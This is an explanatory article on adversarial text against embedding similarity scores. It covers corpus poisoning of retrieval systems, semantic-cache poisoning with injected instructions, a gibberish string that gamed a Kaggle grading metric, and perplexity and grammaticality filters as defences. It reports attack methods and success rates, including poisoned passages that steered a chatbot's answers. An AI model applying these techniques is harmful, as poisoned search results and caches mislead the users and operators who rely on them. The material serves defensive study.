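# Protecting embedding-based similarity scores against adversarial text

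## How embedding-based scoring works and what can be attacked

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, that a model computes from a text. Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can estimate how close two texts are in meaning by computing a similarity score from their vectors. Search engines use this score to rank passages, duplicate detectors use it to compare documents, and services built on large language models (LLMs) use it to detect when a new prompt repeats an old one. Because the score depends only on the vectors, anyone who can choose one of the two texts can look for wording whose vector is close to a target vector even though the meanings differ. Such wording is called adversarial text. Safeguards against it range from checking whether the text is well-formed language to retraining the embedding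 model.

### From text to vector

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pretrained language model then computes a vector for each token that also depends on the tokens around it, and a pooling step combines these vectors into one for the whole text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the design of nearly all current embedding models. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists the usual pooling methods: averaging the token vectors, using the vector of one dedicated summary token or, less commonly, taking the largest value in each coordinate.

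Embedding models compress long texts heavily. The open model BGE-M3, as used in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), converts an input of up to 8,192 tokens into 1,024 numbers, whatever the input's length. There are far more possible 8,192-token texts than possible lists of 1,024 stored numbers, so some different texts must have the same vector.

Pooling alone does not make texts with related meanings score high. That comes from contrastive training. For a text x, a text y⁺ that belongs with it and a set of texts yᵢ⁻ that do not, training lowers the quantity

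−log [ e^(s(x, y⁺)/t) / ( e^(s(x, y⁺)/t) + Σᵢ e^(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/t) ) ]

where s is the similarity score and t is a constant that sets how sharply differences in score count. The quantity approaches zero when the matching text scores far above the others. The training pairs are things like questions with their answers, titles with their articles, and paraphrases. Nothing in the formula directly constrains the score of a string unlike anything in those pairs.

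### Dot product and cosine

The score s is normally one of two formulas. The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves only the angle θ between them:

dot(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … = ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

cosine(q, d) = dot(q, d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = cos θ

Suppose a query has the embedding q = (1, 0) and two documents have the embeddings a = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (1.8, 2.4). The vectors q and a have length 1, and b has length 3. Vector a is closer to q in direction, with a cosine of 0.8 against 0.6 for b, but b has the higher dot product with q, at 1.8 against 0.8 for a. Multiplying b by 10 raises its dot product to 18 and leaves its cosine at 0.6.

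When the score is a dot product, an attacker can change a vector's length as well as its direction. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, found that their adversarial passages had unusually long vectors. Only the document's length can affect a ranking, because the query's length multiplies every document's score by the same factor, as Feng and Watanabe (2026) prove in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*. The query's length can still push a dot product over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to prefer the cosine wherever a threshold is used. Some models, including several in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), scale their output to length one, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine.

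An embedding's length can carry useful information, so discarding it, as the cosine does, may make rankings worse. When Feng and Watanabe fine-tuned the retrieval model Contriever, ranking quality on the search benchmark BEIR was 43.5 out of 100 with the dot product and 41.0 with the cosine. When they started from a general-purpose language model instead, they got 15.4 with the dot product and 42.6 with the cosine, so the better choice evidently depends on the model.

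### Ranking, grading and matching

Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* lists semantic search, document comparison and prompt matching as tasks that rely on embedding similarity, and the attacker's job is different in each.

Semantic search embeds a query, scores it against the passages in a collection and returns the k passages with the highest scores. The user writes the query, and the attacker adds passages to the collection, which is called corpus poisoning. This is easy wherever the public can contribute; Zhong and colleagues mention Wikipedia and Reddit. Because passages are ranked against each other, one with a mediocre score can come first if the collection holds nothing good for the query. Zhong and colleagues count an attack on a query as successful if at least one adversarial passage reaches the top k results, typically the top 20, and they test on queries that the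 attacker has not seen.

In document comparison, the system scores a pair of texts, and the attacker's goal is a higher score. Yüksel describes a contest on the machine-learning platform Kaggle in which entrants saw a text before and after an LLM had transformed it and had to guess the prompt. The organisers scored each guess by cubing the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the real prompt. When the hidden prompt asked for a sea shanty, "Transform this text into a sea shanty" scored 0.97 and "Convert this text into a song" scored 0.64. "Make this text better" identifies nothing about the transformation, yet it scored 0.62, more than the 0.59 for a guess about rap. An attacker in this contest controls only the guess, and succeeds to the extent that their average score over many hidden prompts is higher than the meaning of their guesses merits.

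Prompt matching turns the score into a yes or a no. The main example is the semantic cache, a store in front of an LLM that reuses earlier answers. AWS's *Overview of semantic caching* and Microsoft's *llm semantic cache lookup policy* both document such caches for cloud customers. Each entry holds an earlier prompt, the cache key k, together with its embedding E(k) and the answer it received. For a new prompt q, the cache looks up the nearest key and tests whether

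cosine(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ

for some threshold τ. If so, the user gets the stored answer. If not, the LLM writes a fresh answer, and the cache stores q as a new key beside it.

An attacker can exploit that last step because anyone whose prompt misses adds a key to the cache. The attacker sends a prompt that draws a false or harmful answer from the LLM and also lies close to a question other people are likely to ask. When someone asks that question, the cache returns the attacker's answer. The attacker controls the key and the victim controls the query, and the attack succeeds only if the two score above τ and the stored answer is misleading. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider this worse than corpus poisoning in systems where an LLM reads the search results, because that LLM still processes the poisoned passage before answering, while a cache returns the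 stored answer directly to the user. The attack requires the attacker and victim to share a cache, and the example configuration in Microsoft's *llm semantic cache store policy* keeps each subscriber's entries separate.

Semantic caches also return wrong answers when no one is attacking them. An article on the software trade site InfoQ reports a test on 1,000 banking queries with a threshold of 0.7, in which a customer who no longer wanted a card received instructions for closing an investment account. Raising the threshold does not reliably prevent these errors. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed 63,796 real chat prompts at a threshold of 0.90, only 15.8% of the hits paired prompts that the benchmark counts as equivalent. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tried a threshold of 0.99 on five streams of queries, and in the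 worst case the error rate was still five times their limit.

Adding a constraint to a prompt can change the right answer while barely moving the prompt's vector. If an invalid match scores higher than a valid one, any threshold low enough to admit the valid match also admits the invalid one. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the stored answer is correct. In an example from *Similarity Is Not Validity*, both prompts ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, but the stored answer is wrongly the Matterhorn.

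*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the cache key to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. A cryptographic hash changes completely when the input changes slightly, which makes it hard to aim at a chosen value. A semantic key has to stay similar when the wording changes so that paraphrases match, which makes it easier to aim at. The paper concludes that this weakness is inherent in the design. The comparison explains why no threshold removes the weakness, but not how much a check outside the embedding can help.

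### What the attacker knows

Many embedding models are public, so an attacker often has the weights and can calculate how a change of wording moves the vector. Zhong and colleagues assume this, as do Zhang, Yao and colleagues, whose attacker also knows the matching rule but not the exact wording of the victim's future prompt. Scores alone can also be enough. Yüksel's search against the contest metric compared scores without using the model's internals.

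The attacker in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* has no access to the weights, vectors or scores and does not know the threshold. The attacker can send prompts, infer cache hits from response times and repeated wording, and prepare texts on a public stand-in model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues still report a hit rate of 86%.

It is less clear how much keeping the model secret helps. In 2023, passages that Zhong and colleagues built for one retrieval model worked on fewer than 0.5% of queries against a closely related model, and on none against models from other families. In 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported strong transfer between embedding models. The tasks differ, however, because the 2023 passages had to outrank a large collection on a broad range of unseen queries, whereas a poisoned cache key only has to clear a fixed threshold for one chosen question. Secrecy probably protects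 search more than it protects a cache, if the 2023 result still holds for newer models.

An attacker may also know about the safeguard. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and a test that includes only attackers unaware of the safeguard is easier to pass.

### Measuring a safeguard

The block rate is the share of adversarial texts or matches that a safeguard rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate ones that it rejects. (In much writing on caches, including the InfoQ article and *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a "false positive" is instead a wrong match that the cache accepts.)

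A block rate is informative only alongside the false-positive rate, because a safeguard that rejects everything blocks 100% of attacks. Even with a sensible safeguard, the operator can get almost any block rate by moving the threshold. On one class of attacks in the test set of Zhang, Yao and colleagues, raising the cosine threshold blocks 95.5% of poisoned entries at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 56.9% at 1%.

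A 5% false positive rate is also not obviously small. If a cache serves a million hits a day and a hundred of them are poisoned, the safeguard rejects about 50,000 legitimate hits to catch at most a hundred poisoned ones. Each legitimate hit it rejects requires an extra LLM call, which an operator may accept. In a contest, the same rate would disqualify one honest entry in twenty.

End-to-end attack success is the share of all adversarial texts that get through every stage and cause harm. For a cache, the poisoned entry must score above τ, pass the safeguard and deliver a poisoned answer. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes its attack hit rate only over adversarial prompts whose injected instruction had already worked on the LLM, so that rate is not comparable with one computed over all attempts.

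### A common test set for cache defences

Zhang, Yao and colleagues put their own defence and seven others through the same 2,396 poisoned cache entries, which makes their test set the best available basis for comparing safeguards. The entries fall into three classes:

- **Key collision attack (KCA), 798 entries.** Each combines an injected instruction with a machine-optimised string that pulls the vector towards an ordinary question. For 299 of them the optimiser also kept perplexity down, perplexity being a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text.
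- **Semantic cache poisoning (SCP), 798 entries.** Each attaches a wrong answer to a question by means of one of three fixed templates.
- **Constrained answer poisoning (CAP), 800 entries.** These are fluent rewrites. An LLM rephrased a question so that it also steers towards a wrong answer, while staying within 10% of the typical length of an honest phrasing.

The main runs use a small embedding model, e5-small-v2, with a similarity threshold of 0.90. The LLM behind the cache is Qwen3-8B, and a second LLM judges whether each stored answer is poisoned. Without a defence, end-to-end success is 91.6% for KCA, 80.2% for SCP and 30.0% for CAP. CAP's rate is low because Qwen3-8B mostly fails to give the planted answer, even though 96.4% of the CAP entries clear the similarity threshold. A block rate on CAP therefore counts many entries that would have done no damage.

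Zhang, Yao and colleagues took 499 benign cache hits from each of the two question collections used for the attacks and set every defence to reject a nominal 5% of them. That is about 25 hits per collection, so few cases determine the cut-offs. For a raised cosine threshold on CAP, the 95% confidence interval of the block rate is 17% to 36%. The benign keys are also bare questions, while real users add phrases such as "please answer this question". When the keys included such polite phrases, the same cosine threshold rejected 14.4% of legitimate hits in one collection.

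The test set assumes that the LLM answers every honest rephrasing of the target question correctly, so it does not cover attacks that exploit mistakes the LLM already makes. It also assumes that the cache key contains everything the attacker wrote, so it does not cover caches that store only the last message of a conversation. The group that built the test set also proposes one of the defences being compared, created the CAP class for the same paper, and includes three of the inventors of the key collision attack. Only SCP comes from outside the group.

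## Why a meaningless text can receive a high score

A meaningless text can get a high average score without matching anything in particular if its vector is fairly close to many possible targets. Entrants in a 2024 contest discovered this by experiment, and a short calculation explains it. The same calculation helps explain why planted passages do so well in some searches and poorly in others.

### The prompt-recovery contest

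The Kaggle contest that Yüksel describes, LLM Prompt Recovery, ended in April 2024. Entrants guessed the prompt behind a rewritten text. Gemma, an open LLM from Google, had rewritten about 1,300 texts, which the entrants never saw. The contest computed the cubed cosine from embeddings produced by the model sentence-t5-base. *Business Understanding*, part of an entrant's published notes, says the cube was meant to offset the high scores that embeddings give to wrong guesses. Cubing turns a cosine of 0.9 into 0.73 and a cosine of 0.5 into 0.13, so poor matches lose proportionally more.

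Vague guesses at the prompt still scored well. Yüksel calculated the average similarity of each prompt in a varied pool to all the others. Vague instructions like "Make this text better" often had a higher average similarity than specific ones. Yüksel calls such a prompt a "mean sentence", and it was a useful fallback when the real prompt was hard to guess.

*Iteration 07 pause and analysis*, by the same entrant as *Business Understanding*, reports the same effect on the leaderboard. The guess "Improve the text to this" scored 0.60, more than many submissions in which the much larger model Mixtral had tried to work out the prompt. Adding that sentence to Mixtral's guesses raised their score from 0.61 to 0.63. The gain is no bigger than the entrant's estimate of the leaderboard's uncertainty, 0.02, but it appeared consistently. *Solution Summary*, also by this entrant, reports 0.63 for a single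 fixed sentence. clist.by's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024) shows a score of 0.63 in 468th place among more than 2,000 competitors.

Yüksel then ran an automated search for a better fallback that didn't have to be English. It found the string "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which scored higher on average than any natural-language prompt. Yüksel doesn't report the margin, but credits this line of work with a boost in the rankings. Yüksel finished 11th by combining the string with a model fine-tuned to predict prompts.

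Other leading entrants used similar tricks. *LLM_Prompt_Recovery* (payanotty, 2024) reports that the winning solution gained up to 0.05 by appending an adversarial string to its guesses. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports that a silver-medal team that appended generic prompts scored 0.657. That was 0.059 behind first place, so a gain of 0.05 was large in this contest.

Vague guesses have some merit because, as *Solution Summary* points out, different prompts can produce the same rewrite. If the only change to a sentence is that "beautiful" has become "cute", the prompt may have asked for exactly that replacement, or just for a different choice of words. An entrant who can't tell which has good reason to hedge, and a vague guess at least describes the change accurately, whereas the gibberish string describes nothing. *StyleRec* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for recovering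 prompts from changes in writing style, also reports flaws in using sentence similarity to grade the task.

### Why the best guess points towards the mean

Suppose there are n possible targets with embeddings u₁, …, uₙ, all scaled to length one, and a guess has the embedding g, also of length one. The cosine between the guess and a target is then just their dot product. The average over all the targets is

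(g·u₁ + g·u₂ + … + g·uₙ) / n = g·m, where m = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The vector m is the mean of the targets. Since g has length one, the average score g·m equals ‖m‖, the length of m, times the cosine of the angle between g and m. The score is largest when g points in the same direction as m, and it then equals ‖m‖. The vector g does not need to be close to any individual target to reach this maximum.

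If two equally likely targets lie at 0 and 60 degrees, a guess that reproduces one of them exactly has a cosine of 1 with that target and 0.5 with the other, for an average of 0.75. A guess at 30 degrees matches neither target, but it has a cosine of 0.866 with both, so its average is higher. It still scores higher when the cosines are cubed, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.56 for an exact copy of either target.

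The general comparison is just as simple. If the guess is a copy of a randomly chosen target, its expected average cosine is ‖m‖². The guess that points towards the mean gets ‖m‖. Unless all the targets are identical, ‖m‖ is less than 1, so its square is smaller and the mean wins. (In the example, 0.75 is the square of 0.866.)

This assumes that the guesser has no idea which target is correct. Someone who is confident about the prompt should name it, because an exact match scores 1. Most real guesses fall between these two cases, which fits the contest results, where the best entries combined a predicted prompt with generic text.

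Cubing partly offsets the advantage of a guess near the mean of the targets, because it favours a guess whose cosines vary over one whose cosines are all middling. *Iteration 06 few shot prompt engineering* makes the related point that the cubed score does not penalise high variance. With two targets, the midpoint scores higher than a copy of either target only until the targets are about 74 degrees apart. At 90 degrees, the midpoint averages 0.35 after cubing and a copy of either target averages 0.50.

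The contest's targets were evidently too close together for cubing the cosine to help much. One bland sentence scored 0.60 after cubing, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.84, or an angle of about 32 degrees from a typical hidden prompt. The organisers could have used a larger exponent. With an exponent of 5, copying one of two targets 60 degrees apart scores higher on average than a text midway between them, by 0.52 to 0.49. But a larger exponent also lowers the scores of good guesses that use slightly different words, and the cube was already harsh. Yüksel complains that "Convert this text into a shanty" scored only 0.90 against the same sentence with "sea shanty".

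Gibberish got closer than English to the best vector identified by the calculation, partly because there are many more strings than sentences. Every English sentence is also a string of tokens, so the best string of any kind must score at least as high as the best sentence. A sentence also has to mean something, and its meaning affects where its vector lies. Even a sentence as general as "Make this text better" is specifically about quality. A search that allows nonsense can make any token change that raises the average, and, as explained earlier, the usual training formula does not directly constrain the vectors of such strings. Yüksel also suggests that the high scores are linked to tokens that rarely appeared in a model's training data.

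It was harder to improve on the known generic sentences using ordinary language. In *Solution Summary*, the entrant gave GPT-4 the best public sentences with their scores and asked for a better one, but about eight attempts produced no improvement. This was a small test, and a proper search over English sentences might have done better. Still, it suggests how much an attacker might lose if a check for valid language ruled out the gibberish, although the vague English sentences would still pass.

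### Anisotropy, hubs and long vectors

The highest average cosine a single vector can have with the targets depends on how tightly they are clustered, which ‖m‖ measures. Its square is the average cosine over all pairs of targets, including each target paired with itself. If a model spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero with 768 coordinates, a common size. A hundred mutually perpendicular targets have a mean of length 0.1, so no single vector could have an average cosine above 0.1 with them.

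Many models spread their embeddings unevenly, which is called anisotropy, and give unrelated texts clearly positive cosines. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, compared nine popular retrieval models and found large differences. In one test, the average cosine between search queries and unrelated toxic statements was 0.685 with the model E5 and 0.016 with the model MiniLM. An operator who used E5 with a threshold of 0.6, perhaps because it had worked well with another model, would accept the average unrelated statement.

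E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, and among the models that use cosine similarity, the more anisotropic ones tended to be more vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif hypothesize that when query embeddings fill a wider region, an attacker needs more passages to cover it. They compared only a few models, which also differ in other ways, and left the question of cause to later work.

In a search, a high baseline also raises the scores of genuine passages. The toxic statements averaged 0.685 with E5 but never reached the top ten for any query, because genuine passages scored higher. An attack on search needs a passage that outscores the best genuine passages on many queries, and a high average cosine doesn't guarantee that. Anisotropy therefore does the most obvious damage where the absolute score matters, as in a graded contest or a cache with a fixed threshold.

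A hub is a text whose vector is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs can arise without any attack. A text whose vector points towards the mean has an advantage with every query, and if the other candidates score nearly the same, a small advantage is enough to make it a near neighbour of many queries. Generic text is a likely candidate. But if the collection contains a close match for a query, that match will rank above the generic text, so a high average similarity alone doesn't make a text a hub. Ben-Tov and Sharif design their adversarial passages to be hubs, so a defender can look for such passages by detecting hubs, as some safeguards do.

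When the score is a dot product, a passage near the mean can outrank a perfect match if its vector is longer. If the two earlier targets, at 0 and 60 degrees, are queries, a passage at 30 degrees with length 2 has a dot product of 1.73 with both. A passage of length 1 that points exactly at one of the queries has a dot product of only 1 with it, so the passage in the middle ranks higher for both queries. This could never happen with cosine similarity.

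Lengthening a passage's embedding vector raises its score only if the vector is less than 90 degrees from the query's, since otherwise the dot product is zero or negative. Anisotropy makes this condition easy to meet, and so makes length easier to exploit, because the mean embedding is less than 90 degrees from nearly every query.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models using the dot product were generally more vulnerable, and that attacks succeeded more often on models where the attacks produced longer vectors. With Contriever, their adversarial passages had an average dot product of 3.45 with the target query, compared with 1.41 for passages padded with the query. They could not explain why vectors can be much longer in some models than in others, but one safeguard is to limit vector length.

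### From one contest to search engines

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues ran the first large test of this idea in search. They used Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, to build 50 adversarial passages of 50 tokens each, then added the passages to other collections. In a collection of financial documents, at least one passage reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of the questions, although the researchers had used no financial questions to build the passages. The rate was 97.2% on questions from the website Quora and 69.6% on a collection of arguments.

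The financial collection has only 57,000 passages, so 50 additions are nearly 0.1% of it. More importantly, these figures all come from the original Contriever, which its developers trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. Supervised retrievers, which are trained on such pairs, resisted the attack much better. The table gives the percentage of unseen Natural Questions queries for which an adversarial passage reached the top 20.

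| Model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, original | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on labelled search data | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE (supervised) | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR (supervised) | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

Extra passages help because the attacker can group similar queries and aim a passage at the mean of each group. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every model in the table. Fifty passages of only 10 tokens each still worked on 63.5% of queries against the fine-tuned Contriever, so a minimum length would be a weak defence. The attack had no effect on BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and even passages built specifically against BM25 failed on every query.

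An attacker usually wants the passage to communicate something, but in 2023 this requirement made attacks less successful. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed conspiracy claim, the attack's success rate against the original Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

Later work makes the supervised models look less safe than they did. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a stronger attack, in which each of the attacker's passages begins with the attacker's message, followed by an optimised string. They assume the attacker has the model's weights but can't read the collection of 8.8 million passages. They varied what the attacker knows about the queries, and the results fit the calculation above, in which a longer mean vector allows a single vector to reach a higher average similarity.

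If the attacker knows the exact query, the mean is the query itself. In a test with 50 queries, one passage per query ranked first every time on all nine models. The 2023 method reached the top ten in only 35% of cases with E5 and 27% with GTR-T5, even though Ben-Tov and Sharif gave it extra information. Much of the apparent resistance of such models was therefore due to the weakness of the 2023 attack.

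Queries on the same topic lie fairly close together, so the attack can work even when the attacker knows only the topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif built passages from half of the queries on each of eight topics and tested them on the other half. With ten passages, about one in a million in the corpus, the attack reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine models. Contriever was highly susceptible to this narrower attack even after fine-tuning on labelled data. Ben-Tov and Sharif regard Contriever as unusually vulnerable and object to how often attack papers rely on it, which is a good reason not to quote the 94% figure as if it applied to embedding search in general.

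If the attacker wants to appear for queries on every subject, the mean of the query embeddings is short and the attack is much weaker. A single passage reached the top ten for none of the queries, and a hundred passages reached it for 5% to 20% of queries on most models. Supervised models still resist this attacker fairly well, but someone promoting a product or a rumour is more likely to care about one topic than every topic.

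Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured how much of the difficulty comes from finding the right words. They inserted the ideal vectors directly into the index, without any text, and compared the results with those of real passages aimed at one topic. The real passages achieved most of what the ideal vectors did, so on these models the attack is already close to the best that aiming at the mean can achieve. A better search for wording would gain little without a better target, because the vector with the highest average similarity does not necessarily reach the top ten most often.

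The passages also worked outside the benchmark. Ben-Tov and Sharif hid ten passages, built against MiniLM for queries about Harry Potter, in the text of the novels. They then loaded the novels into OpenWebUI, a chat application that searches a user's documents before answering. OpenWebUI split the text into chunks that often mixed adversarial and ordinary text. An adversarial passage still reached the top three search results for 65% of 20 questions, compared with 5% when the attackers' message had no optimised string attached. The chatbot's answers turned against Harry Potter for seven of the 20 questions (35%). That rate is very uncertain with so few questions, but the passages worked against one of the less anisotropic models, even though the attackers did not control how the text was split.

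In a second trial, the researchers advertised an invented phone brand to people asking for buying advice. Ten optimised passages put the brand in the top ten for 76.2% of unseen queries on E5. The iPhone, which nearly 115,000 passages mention, appeared for 75.0%. Ten copies of the advertisement without the optimised strings never reached the top ten.

Yüksel suspected that larger commercial embedding models would make such attacks harder but not impossible. The best direct evidence so far is a small experiment by Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a software framework for finding adversarial strings. They attacked E5 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. OpenAI does not publish its model's weights, so they could only submit texts and look at the embeddings it returned. They again added ten passages to a collection of about 8 million. They built the passages from 61 queries about Harry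 Potter and tested them on 62 others. At least one passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of the test queries, depending on the model.

That result limits how much protection an operator can expect from secrecy. The very low transfer between models that Zhong and colleagues reported applies to an attacker who builds passages on one model and uses them against another. An attacker who can buy embeddings from the same service as the victim does not need passages to transfer. Keeping the weights private then offers little protection, although keeping the choice of embedding model private might still help.

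The framework also makes it easier to borrow methods from other kinds of attack. The search that worked on OpenAI's model came from research on jailbreaking, or getting an LLM to comply with requests it should refuse. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 search methods on jailbreaking and on attacks against four embedding models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Better jailbreaking methods are therefore likely to improve attacks on embedding models too, and testing a safeguard only against methods from 2023 is not a hard test. The experiment on OpenAI's model covered only one topic and one fairly small model, without defences.

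## Pairing the score with a check for valid language

Yüksel suggests a simple fix for the prompt-recovery contest, combining the similarity score with a classifier that detects valid English. A guess would then need both a vector close to the hidden prompt's and wording that the classifier accepts. Yüksel does not expect this to end the gaming, because entrants could still search for high-scoring text that is grammatical or that gets past the classifier. The classifier would at least have ruled out most strings like "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea".

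A second model that checks for valid language is attractive because it adds information the embedding may lack. For instance, a model trained to predict ordinary text gives gibberish a low probability. An operator can also add the check without retraining the embedding model.

The check should cover only the text that the attacker controls. In search, this means the passages, since checking queries would do nothing against corpus poisoning and would penalise people who don't type full sentences.

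### Gates, products and weighted sums

Suppose a text has a similarity score s, and the second model gives it a validity score v between 0 and 1. The operator can combine the two with a gate, a product or a weighted sum:

gate: s if v ≥ c, otherwise 0

product: s × v

weighted sum: w × s + (1 − w) × v

Here c is the lowest acceptable validity and w is the weight on similarity. The invented scores below show how the choice matters.

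| Text | s | v | Gate (c = 0.7) | Product | Weighted sum (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial match | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Nonsense | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Half-fluent nonsense | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

The weighted sum is the weakest rule. With these weights, an extra 0.1 of similarity offsets a loss of 0.4 in validity, so even the plain nonsense scores higher than the genuine match. Weighting validity more heavily would help, but it would also raise the scores of fluent text unrelated to the target.

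The product is stricter. A cosine is at most 1, so the product is at most v, and a text with a validity of 0.2 cannot score above 0.2. But the half-fluent nonsense still outscores the honest match. The protection is even weaker if s is a dot product, because a long enough vector can offset any validity above zero. The product can also disturb the ranking of honest texts. A passage with a similarity of 0.85 and a validity of 0.90 scores 0.77, below a slightly worse match with a similarity of 0.80 and a validity of 0.98, which scores 0.78.

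With a gate, no amount of similarity makes up for a validity below c, and differences in polish above c have no effect. Its weakness is that an attacker who reaches c can put all remaining effort into similarity. The gate is still the best of the three against nonsense, provided that some threshold separates nonsense from honest text, which depends on how the operator measures validity.

### Acceptability classifiers and language identification

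A grammatical-acceptability classifier is a language model fine-tuned on sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It estimates the probability that a new sentence is acceptable, and this probability can serve directly as v. Such a classifier is probably the closest match to what Yüksel had in mind.

One difficulty is that the classifier's training data may not resemble adversarial text. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a well-known English dataset, takes its examples from linguistics publications, where an unacceptable sentence is often only one mistake away from a good one. Strings of word fragments are much further from good English. A classifier trained on this corpus may well reject them, but its behaviour on inputs so unlike its training data is hard to predict, and the embedding model is exploitable for the same reason. Developers can add machine-made gibberish to the unacceptable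 examples, although the classifier may then learn to recognise only that kind.

Such classifiers also tend to work on single sentences, so the operator has to split a document and decide how many bad sentences to tolerate. A grammatical sentence can still be meaningless, as in Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously."

A language identifier estimates which language a text is in, often from short sequences of characters. It takes little enough compute to run on every text, and it works well on ordinary text in the wrong language. It detects gibberish poorly because it normally has to pick some language, and a string of English fragments resembles English more than any other language. The operator can require a minimum confidence, but short legitimate texts also get low confidence. Yüksel's string starts with two English words and ends with the letters of the Romanian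 word "lucrarea" ("the work"), so it is unclear how a language identifier should classify it.

A cruder check could reject texts with repeated phrases or unknown words. *LaCache* reports testing both rules as additions to its defence for semantic caches. They brought no measurable gain in security and reduced legitimate hits. However, the defence was already blocking nearly all of the attacks, so the extra rules had little left to catch.

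### Perplexity and how to dilute it

Most of the published measurements concern perplexity. A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's loss, which is large for a surprising token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all n tokens w₁, …, wₙ:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

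A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. A perplexity gate rejects any text whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

The number depends on the model that computes it, so a limit chosen for one model doesn't carry over to another. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) found that ordinary passages from Natural Questions averaged 28.4 with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 22.7 with the larger Llama-2-7B.

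Averaging can hide a few odd tokens among many ordinary ones. In a 200-token passage where 190 tokens have a loss of 3 and ten have a loss of 10, the average loss is (190 × 3 + 10 × 10) / 200 = 3.35. This gives a perplexity of about 28.5, compared with about 20 without the odd tokens. Both figures look normal. With a limit of 50, the passage could contain up to 26 such tokens and still pass.

A straightforward fix is to compute perplexity over a short sliding window and reject the text if any window's perplexity is too high. A window that covers exactly the ten unusual tokens has a perplexity of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, far higher than that of ordinary prose.

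But checking windows produces more false alarms, because each passage has many windows that could exceed the limit. Suppose 1% of ordinary ten-token windows do. A 200-token passage has 20 windows that don't overlap, and if they exceed the limit independently, about 18% of ordinary passages contain at least one that does. To bring that down to 1%, the operator has to raise the limit until only about one ordinary window in 2,000 exceeds it. That limit may still be low enough to catch raw gibberish, but it lets through more strings that are merely awkward.

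### From gibberish to fluent passages

In 2023, perplexity looked like an easy way to detect adversarial text in search. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to score ordinary Wikipedia passages and ten of the adversarial passages they had built against Contriever. The score was the average log-likelihood per token, which falls as perplexity rises, and it separated the two groups almost perfectly.

This test used ten passages from an attack that was not designed to produce natural-looking text. Its search could replace any token, so little ordinary text remained to dilute the odd tokens. Zhong and colleagues warned that future attackers might build fluency into the search. Song, Rush and Shmatikov had already done something similar in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), which describes unrelated texts that models score as similar, including some made to evade a perplexity filter.

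More recent attacks produce text with much lower perplexity. Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, generated nonsense documents whose vectors stay close to those of real ones. Across six collections, the average perplexity of these documents under a small Llama model ranged from 159 to 522, compared with 6,033 to 59,469 for a faster version of the 2023 method. Real documents with 30% of their tokens replaced at random also had higher perplexity than the nonsense documents, at 1,638 to 10,266.

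Low perplexity did not make the documents meaningful. When Li, Lupart and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each document answered the query, the reply was no for at least 94% of them on every collection. Three human experts who looked at a sample of 30 said no 90% of the time. The attack was not explicitly designed to lower perplexity. Its last step is a model that predicts each token from the context of the whole document, which the researchers think is why the result statistically resembles natural text.

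Li, Lupart and colleagues found that perplexity could hardly distinguish their documents from the real top results on the collection of Quora questions, although it easily detected the older attack. They show this only for Quora, where the average document is 11 words long. Short texts have erratic perplexities, as the section on false rejections explains, so a filter may do better on longer passages. The lower-perplexity documents also reached the top ten less often than those of the older method on all six collections, for instance 49% against 77% on Natural Questions. The two methods were about equal overall at reaching the top 50.

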